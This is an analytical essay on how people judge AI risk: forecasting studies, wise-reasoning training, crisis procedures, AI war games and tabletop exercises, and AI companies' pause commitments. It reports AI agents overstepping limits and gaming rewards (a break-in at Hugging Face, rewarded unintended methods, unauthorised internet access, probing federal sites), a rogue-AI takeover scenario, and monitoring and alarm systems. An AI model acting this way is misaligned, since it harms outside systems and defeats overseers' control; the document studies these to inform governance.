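The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert predictions found that accuracy fell the further ahead experts looked, but it had no direct evidence on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile. Kahneman and Klein cited the study in concluding that long-term political forecasting was impossible, but Tetlock doesn't read it that way.

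He has since scored some forecasts that do reach that far. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. When predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error about 40% lower than other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage in predicting which borders would change. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

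The nuclear result is encouraging but fragile, because it rests on 4 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has not been slow-moving.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. AI systems scored much higher than forecasters expected on tests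 of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Basing forecasts on past rates of change is usually a good habit, but it may have misled them when the pace was changing.

It is also hard to check whether someone estimates small probabilities accurately. In the previous section's example, a company should slow down if the chance that its safeguards fail is above about 5.4%. If someone gives a hundred different events a 5% chance each, and those estimates are accurate, about five of the events should happen, but three or seven often would by luck. A hundred forecasts are therefore too few to tell whether the person's 5% is accurate enough for such a decision.

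People can at least learn to combine small risks correctly. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a month and the months are independent, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people who average the monthly risks would say 2%, while people who add them would say 48%. People can practise this on problems with known answers, without any experience of AI disasters.

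### Stepping back from one's own side

Good forecasters can still misjudge a conflict they are part of. Psychologists use the term *wise reasoning* for habits such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering how a situation might change and taking other people's viewpoints seriously. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested a simple way to encourage these habits, running two experiments with a total of 555 Canadian and American adults. In the first, participants kept a diary for a month, writing about the most important experience of each day. Some wrote in the first person, and others wrote about themselves in the third person.

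People who wrote in the third person later reasoned more wisely about difficult events involving other people than they had before. In a week-long experiment, third-person writers showed the same advantage over first-person writers and over a group given no instructions about pronouns. Because participants were randomly assigned, the exercise probably caused the change. But the researchers measured how people thought about their own quarrels and friendships, which are very different from a board's decision about whether to stop a training run. Before a vote, a director could still try the exercise for free by writing a page about what "she" should do.

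### Two crises, many of the same people

Organisations can also change how a group uses the judgement it already has. The classic comparison is between President Kennedy's two Cuban crises. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The CIA officials who promoted the plan were also the ones assessing it, and secrecy had kept out many specialists who could have challenged them. If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape into the mountains, but a late change of landing site had put about 80 miles of swamp and jungle in the way. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's aides, later admitted that the White House had not fully realised this.

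Eighteen months later, Kennedy faced the Soviet missiles with many of the same advisers, including his secretaries of state and defence, but he ran the discussions differently. Separate groups wrote up the case for an air strike and the case for a blockade, then criticised each other's papers. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely, and he brought in outsiders who knew the Soviet leaders. Many advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, but the blockade gained support over several days. The psychologist Irving Janis used the two cases in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to argue that better procedures can prevent a close-knit group from agreeing on a disastrous plan.

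Historians have reasons to doubt that the procedure deserves so much credit. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, listened to the secret recordings of the meetings and found that the president was often more cautious than the group. On 27 October, most of his advisers opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Kennedy settled the matter with a few of them and secretly offered the trade without telling the rest. He therefore bypassed the committee on one of the decisions that did most to end the crisis.

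The two cases also differed in other ways. The CIA chiefs behind the Bay of Pigs had left by the time of the missile crisis, and Kennedy had learned to distrust confident military advice. He also had almost a week to deliberate before the public knew about the missiles. His advisers didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, so even a careful debate could have led to an invasion that started a nuclear war. Dean Acheson, who had argued for an air strike, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

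The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the procedure helped. But they are a good reason to keep the parts that correct a specific mistake of 1961, especially having a plan assessed by people who aren't promoting it. That takes little time, and it would help even if Kennedy's own caution mattered more than the procedure in 1962.

### Testing a historical analogy

Kennedy's advisers also argued about whether a surprise air strike on Cuba would be like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy and others said it would, but Acheson replied that the comparison was false because the United States had publicly warned the Soviets. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, proposes a way to handle such arguments. Officials first sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed.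 Then, before drawing any lesson, they list how the past case is like the present one and how it differs.

People often compare the development of advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They often use the comparison to argue for a large state-run effort to build advanced AI first. AI companies in the United States and China are known to be competing, but it is unclear how far apart they are and whether their safeguards work. It is an assumption that the first to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage.

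The likenesses are real. Both cases involve a feared rival, a small number of specialists and a technology that political leaders barely understand. The differences matter more for the proposed lesson:

| | Manhattan Project | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | The US Army, with contractors | Competing companies with millions of customers |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity |
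| Proof of success | A test explosion in July 1945 | Disputed measures of ability |
| Effect of theft | The thief still has to make the material | The thief can run copies of a stolen model, given enough chips |
| Behaviour once built | Does nothing until someone uses it | May act unexpectedly, and can help build its successor |

A state takeover might still be wise, but the analogy doesn't show that it would be. The bomb project had a clear end point and a product that stayed where people put it. A government that took over an AI company would have to decide repeatedly whether the next model was safe to build.

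Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new facts would change one's mind. The question came from Russell Alexander, a public health expert who asked what evidence would make officials reconsider the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. The Manhattan Project shows why it is useful. Its scientists had joined largely because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was far from building one, yet the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Anyone who supports an AI race because of a rival could write down beforehand what they would do if the rival turned out to be far behind.

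### Preparing oneself

*How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a 2021 post by Eli Tyre on the forum LessWrong, starts from the claim that most work on making AI safe will happen in the last few months or years before very powerful systems arrive. If so, much of the job beforehand is preparing the people who will do that work. For example, they should already have learned the subjects they will need and be in a position to get their ideas into the systems that companies deploy.

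Tyre expected radically better research tools to arrive perhaps every month, so he thought people should practise learning new ones quickly. He suggested spending a week or a month each year working as productively as possible regardless of cost, to find out which expensive kinds of help are worth having in an emergency. He also warned against giving up rest, and wanted people to find out how much rest lets them get the most done, rather than take the least they can manage. He didn't know what to recommend for staying steady while so much is at stake, but wondered about meditation, or about studying people in the past who had to act while their families were in danger.

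One reply proposed "fire drills", in which a team spends a day or a week acting as if, say, Google's DeepMind had announced a breakthrough, journalists were calling and there was an emergency meeting that night. In a "snap drill", the team would try to finish two months' goals in a week. The research group AI Impacts had discussed such drills but never tried one. Other replies suggested building trust in groups of two to four people, and settling who would declare that crunch time had begun, so that people didn't waste time arguing about whether it had. One writer reported working far better on a prescription stimulant.

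The post presents these ideas as brainstorming, and the evidence for them varies widely:

- **Rest.** There is strong evidence that losing sleep impairs attention and memory. The best working rhythm for a particular researcher is something each person would have to test.
- **Small teams.** The forecasting experiments support working in teams, and superforecasters kept improving when they worked together. Those teams had 12 members and much easier problems.
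- **Drills.** Group exercises have a research literature of their own, but nobody has tested the drills in the replies.
- **New tools and all-out weeks.** Both are cheap to try on a small scale. A team could record how much useful work it finishes in an ordinary week and in an all-out one, and check the quality a month later.
- **Steadiness.** Writing about oneself in the third person may help people step back from a conflict. Whether it works when they are frightened is a separate question.
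- **Stimulants.** One person's report is no evidence that they improve anyone else's judgement, and people should take them only on medical advice.

How hard to push also depends on how long the emergency lasts. Anna Salamon argued this in an essay read on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), after noting that people were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. Skipping exercise and time with friends may do no harm for a week, but it is a bad plan for five years. *Policy career planning* recommends preparing broadly and staying close to where decisions will be made, because nobody can predict when the important openings will come.

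## Do war games and scenario exercises improve later decisions?

Groups can also rehearse emergencies, and several organisations now run exercises on advanced AI. In a *tabletop exercise*, people play decision-makers and talk through a scenario. A war game usually adds an opponent who is trying to win. Both are good at exposing missing plans and powers, but nobody has shown that taking part in an AI exercise improves people's decisions in a real AI crisis. The closest test comes from pandemics, because Britain and the United States both rehearsed one in the years before COVID-19.

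### A cyberattack in two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran with four groups in 2025. The players sit as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each represents one office's interests, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. The session lasts two hours and needs no preparation.

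In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. An expert briefs the players and answers questions, but they have to advise the president without being told who is responsible.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again, and then the facilitator asks them to reassess their first advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done before it. A notetaker records the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from all four runs.

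RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first turn has no effect on the second. A group that wants to shut down every data centre faces the same rogue agents as a group that blames China. The fixed script makes the runs easier to compare, but they can't show which response would have worked.

The exercises did show how much the response depended on identifying the attacker. Players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for military communications.

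They also doubted that the government could shut down particular kinds of robots or vehicles, or that it knew which ones were at risk. The best guide they had for deciding what to disconnect first was the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

A much milder version of the scenario happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. So attribution was a real problem, as the players had expected. But RAND's designers had picked a risk that experts were already discussing, and one partial match doesn't show that their scenarios predict anything.

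### Three programmes compared

Robot Insurgency belongs to RAND's Infinite Potential series. In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already and asks the US government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, which led to proposals for better disease surveillance and for monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

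*Intelligence Rising* is an older game about an AI race between the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began as a free-form role play in 2018 and gained firmer rules a year later. Players choose policies and research investments, some of them secret, and facilitators determine the results, partly by rolling dice. Players can therefore change the course of the story, unlike those in *Robot Insurgency*.

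The AI Futures Project's exercise also follows the players' choices. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, with a scenario that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI as good at coding as its best engineers. Players take roles such as the US government, China, the press, and the company's leaders and safety team, and they play month by month. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and on its *About Us* page it offers to run the exercise for others or let them run it themselves.

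| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | Infinite Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players' roles | Governments and AI companies | Governments, one leading company, press and public | Usually the president's senior advisers |
| What decides events | Players' moves, facilitators' rulings and dice | Players' moves, month by month | A script with two turns |
| Sessions | 43 in about four years | About 25 by April 2025, more since | 52 in about a year, "hundreds" by a later count |
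| Participants | Teams from research, industry and government | More than 200 | 10 to 16 a session |
| Reported lessons | Races are unstable; agreements form but are hard to keep; weak cybersecurity can change who leads | Used mainly to write and test a scenario | Governments lack ways to verify claims, trace attacks and act quickly |

The figure of 200 for the AI Futures Project comes second-hand from SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals. For RAND, Rich Girven of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, while RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the higher count. These numbers measure only activity, and a programme could run many sessions without improving anyone's later decisions.

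### What players find out

Exercises help find gaps in authority because someone has to try to use it. Planners can write that "the government" will disconnect infected machines, but in a game one player has to give the order, and another may point out that the machines belong to a foreign company.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed. The players also had trouble saying when the growing number of attacks became a national crisis, which a trigger agreed in advance would have settled. In the second turn,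 a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

Games can also produce moves that planners missed. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent may think of some. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then overwhelmed the American fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers brought the ships back and restricted what he could do next. They had reason to continue because thousands of troops were waiting to train, but the later American victory was weak evidence of how the fleet would do against someone like him.

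### Why a game cannot give the odds

The share of games that end well depends on the scenario, the rules and the participants. As with the 16 invented futures for a company's slowdown, that share is not an estimate of how likely a good outcome is.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has explained how it built its scenarios, so the designers' influence is easy to see. They chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI greatly speeds up AI research and whether a global safety agreement exists, which give 512 combinations. They removed the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. They left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They didn't think such futures unlikely, but they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. This is a sensible way to choose what to rehearse,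 and CFG says its scenarios are not predictions.

The AI Futures Project's exercise assumes that progress accelerates after January 2028, so players can disagree about what to do but never face a scenario in which ideas get harder to find and the acceleration fades.

The choice of players matters just as much. The four Robot Insurgency groups totaled 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in one session, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. RAND looked for officials who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and asked its own AI specialists for recommendations. Someone who thinks rogue AI is a silly idea would probably decline to play, but could still help make decisions in a real crisis.

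Four runs are also very few. All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if only 47% of all possible groups cared about it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The scenario also deliberately hid the attacker, which made the question likely.

To learn what causes a decision, designers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to this with a 580-player crisis game, comparing the choices of groups that faced different cyber threats to nuclear weapons. RAND could do something similar in Robot Insurgency by telling only half its groups at the start that AI agents were responsible. Instead, its team made small changes to the game between runs to sharpen the discussion, which probably improved the sessions but made their results harder to compare.

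Role play may still help people predict what an opponent will do. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Kesten Green (2005) used descriptions of eight conflicts whose outcomes the participants didn't know. Students who only thought about the conflicts picked the real decision 32% of the time, and game theorists did so 31% of the time. When students acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time. But these were conflicts between people, with a short list of possible decisions. Nobody knows how to play a rogue AI accurately, and players may base their guesses about its motives on films they have seen.

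### Two rehearsals before COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days, they responded to the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, was one of the players.

The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. It also questioned whether care homes and other social care services could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free up beds. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many of them without a COVID test.

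The report contained 22 detailed lessons, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of them by June 2020. Officials had set up a group to advise on ethical questions and drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the act in under a week in March 2020, so the exercise did save time in this case. But officials had not finished work on expanding social care in an emergency, and much of the follow-up had stopped in 2018 and 2019 while they prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

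Players in Cygnus also rehearsed for the wrong disease. By week seven of the outbreak, the virus was already widespread, so they had no reason to practise containing it with mass testing, border controls or a lockdown. Earlier that year, a much smaller exercise called Alice had dealt with MERS, a coronavirus. Its participants raised contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment, all of which mattered in 2020, but few people outside the health agencies knew about the exercise. The public learned the details only in 2021, after a freedom of information request.

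The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu from China to Chicago, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October said agencies were confused about who was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, needles and other equipment.

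The first American COVID case came about three months after that draft. White House officials later pointed to a September 2019 executive order on flu vaccines, but it did little for a coronavirus. Three months was too short to build new mask factories, but it was long enough to decide which agency was in charge. The White House still moved the lead from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency during the emergency, in March 2020.

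South Korea had even less time between its exercise and the pandemic, and used it better. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a Korean family caught an unidentified pneumonia in China. They devised a method for identifying an unknown virus and used it when the first suspected COVID patient appeared a month later, as Reuters (2020) reported in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*. The exercise doesn't fully explain South Korea's success, since the government had already changed its laws and expanded testing after a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015. But it involved the people who would do the work and produced a method they could use.

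In both Britain and the United States, finding a weakness through an exercise was not enough to get it fixed, even with senior people taking part. Nobody can say how either country would have fared without its exercises.

### What controlled experiments add

The best experimental evidence is about debriefs, in which people discuss what they did and how to improve it. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Those who debriefed performed about 25% better on average than those who didn't. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for something that takes so little effort.

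However, most of these people were practicing tasks they would do again, in settings such as medical simulations and military training. Their debriefs could compare what they did with a known good performance. A player who advised the president to isolate China has no such standard to learn from, and may only become more confident in the advice.

Researchers could test AI exercises directly by randomly giving half the groups an exercise and the other half a briefing of the same length, then putting everyone through an unfamiliar simulated crisis six months later. Judges who didn't know which groups had practised would score whether each group asked for the right information, noticed conflicts between its actions and left irreversible options until last. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for debriefs, researchers would need about 35 groups of each kind. RAND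 has already run more sessions than that, but getting several hundred busy officials to come back for the second crisis would be harder.

### Getting from a lesson to a change

People can easily agree with a finding such as "the government needs a better way to shut down robots" and then ignore it. It becomes a task when someone writes that a named official will give the National Security Council a list of the largest robot fleets by 1 March, with a telephone number for each operator and a test of whether the operator can switch the machines off. Someone senior then has to check on 1 March that the list exists.

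In May 2026, the US Army held an exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the scenario, an enemy used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences, possibly faster than people could respond. Afterwards, the Army planned to buy some of the AI tools that the exercise had suggested and give them to two cyber defence units to test. It could skip the usual years of procurement because it had set money aside beforehand and the tools already existed. An official quoted by Breaking Defense thought changes to policy and organisation might matter more than the software.

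Senior players help mainly because they can assign people and money before they leave the room. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees played through a Chinese cyber campaign, with an AI agent in the role of Beijing. They had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or make things worse. Legislators can turn their answers into laws or budgets. Defense One (2026) reports that the organisers asked journalists to leave so that the players could speak freely. That is reasonable during the game, but if the list of agreed tasks stays private too, nobody outside can ask why a task is late. Britain, for example, published its report on Exercise Cygnus only in October 2020, after a leak.

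Repeating an exercise shows whether the fixes work. The second session should start with the list of robot fleets from the first, and someone should try the telephone numbers. After COVID-19, the UK inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. That timetable is too slow for AI, which changes so quickly that RAND sets its scenarios only 12 to 18 months ahead. On a three-year cycle, the imagined date would have passed at least 18 months before the next exercise.

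## Do commitments made in advance hold when they are tested?

AI companies have published rules for when they would stop training a model or keep it from the public. Two sets of these rules came under pressure in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause, but it withdrew the pledge before the hardest parts applied. OpenAI followed some of its written rules when a model became dangerous enough to trigger them, but it improvised most of its pauses.

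### Why promises are useful and hard to keep

If directors decide which safeguards a model needs before they are under pressure, they don't have to argue about it in the week a rival launches. An early commitment also lets engineers know what they have to build, and a rival may be more willing to hold back if it trusts the company to do the same.

Commitments made in advance can fail because of *time inconsistency*, which means that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it won't build flood defences. If people build houses there anyway, protecting them becomes the better choice, so the government builds the defences. People expect this, so the announcement doesn't deter them from building.

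A company that promises to pause has the same problem. Suppose the promise earns it 15 points of goodwill from regulators, customers and recruits. When the time comes, pausing costs 30, while carrying on without safeguards costs 20 on average (a 5% chance of losing 400). The numbers are invented:

promise and pause: 15 − 30 = −15

never promise, and carry on: −20

promise, then carry on: 15 − 20 = −5

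The company does better by keeping the promise than by never making it, but it does best by making the promise and then breaking it. If other people realize this, they won't give the company any goodwill in the first place. They will believe the promise only if breaking it would lose the company more than 10 extra points, perhaps through a fine or because its best staff would leave.

Some promises also turn out to be unwise. If a careless rival is about to take the lead, keeping a promise to pause could make everyone less safe. A company can write an exception for that case, but it will usually judge for itself whether the exception applies, and by then it will want to say yes.

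### The parts of an if-then commitment

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. It needs a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and an action to take if the safeguard is missing. The table gives two examples, one from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and one from the policy that Anthropic (2026) has since replaced.

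| Part | OpenAI's rule on hacking | Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold ("Critical" at OpenAI) | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons |
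| Test | Automated tests, with deeper checks by experts if needed | Tests of biological knowledge, backed by a laboratory trial |
| Required safeguard | Protections that meet a "Critical standard", to be specified later | "ASL-3" protections, such as filters on dangerous content and measures against theft of the model |
| If the safeguard is missing | Halt further development | Don't train or deploy the model |

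Anthropic had described its ASL-3 protections in detail, so its engineers knew what to build, and it switched them on in May 2025. ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not worked out its Critical standard. That omission became important in August 2026.

OpenAI has a similar rule for AI research. It must halt development, again until a Critical standard exists, if either of two conditions is met. The first is that a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The second is that a model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the company can sustain that pace for several months. The second condition would be met very late, because after three months at that speed the company would already have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

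### How Anthropic's pledge ended

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that commitment but loosened some of the rules around it. A model that could copy itself and adapt without help would no longer trigger the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It would instead trigger more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that the ability itself required them. The company also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations, up from three, because teams had been testing often instead of thoroughly.

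Anthropic thinks its Responsible Scaling Policy worked at ASL-3. The policy pushed the company to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But this was an easy test, since Anthropic could afford the safeguards and build them without anyone else's help.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report which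 found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision, Firstpost reports.

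Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that meets the policy's threshold of doubling the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

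Anthropic does not promise to delay outside those two situations. The old policy made stopping the default when safeguards were missing, but under the new one Anthropic continues unless it has good evidence about its competitors. That evidence is hard to get because competitors keep their plans and safeguards secret. This may already matter, since METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up puts Anthropic close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and still included the appendix on competitors.

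According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes its first reaction as "rather negative" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but also notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place and must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

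*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The paper says people had wrongly come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning a commitment the company couldn't get out of.

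This answers the charge of bad faith, but it also supports much of the critics' case. A company that can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes too hard to keep hasn't solved the problem of time inconsistency, and anyone who relied on the pledge had less protection than they thought. Anthropic has a better case for the change itself, because pausing alone might well achieve little. But it already knew about competition in 2023. By its own account, the difference was that governments hadn't provided the help it had hoped for by the time the harder safeguards were due.

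A notice period would make such promises firmer. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice before weakening a commitment, it could still respond to new circumstances, but it couldn't drop the commitment in the week it was due.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities (High is the level below Critical) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

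These conditions prevent two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But a third company with almost no safeguards could lower the minimum safeguards required of both. OpenAI did not mention the exception when it explained its decisions in August and September 2026, so those decisions show how it behaved under its ordinary rules.

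### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods.

The framework did not require OpenAI to stop training after such an incident. If safeguards seem not to be working, it requires the company to check the evidence and review the safeguards. It also requires protection against misaligned models before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for hacking, but it is debatable whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as one. So OpenAI improvised by stopping its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then letting work resume piece by piece.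 For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but the warning signs before the break-in were in the agents' behavior. A rule to stop any run in which agents attacked their own test environment might have been triggered weeks earlier.

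On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model forecast to reach that level, and requires development to halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any Astra work that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Other work on the model continued.

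If the new controls count as the missing standard, OpenAI followed the rule, but it wrote the standard while already trying to meet it. If they don't, it should have stopped all further development of Astra. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and described a new alarm system. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is better suited to a fast transition than the framework because it names the people responsible, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing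 needed to run the models it covers.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

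The framework requires a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish one with these results, so readers couldn't tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable or narrow pass. The framework lists restricted access as an acceptable safeguard, and when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This decision followed the written plan more closely than any other OpenAI made that summer.

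**September pause.** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access without permission on 20 September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, which would mean the pause began on 20 September. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the others later.

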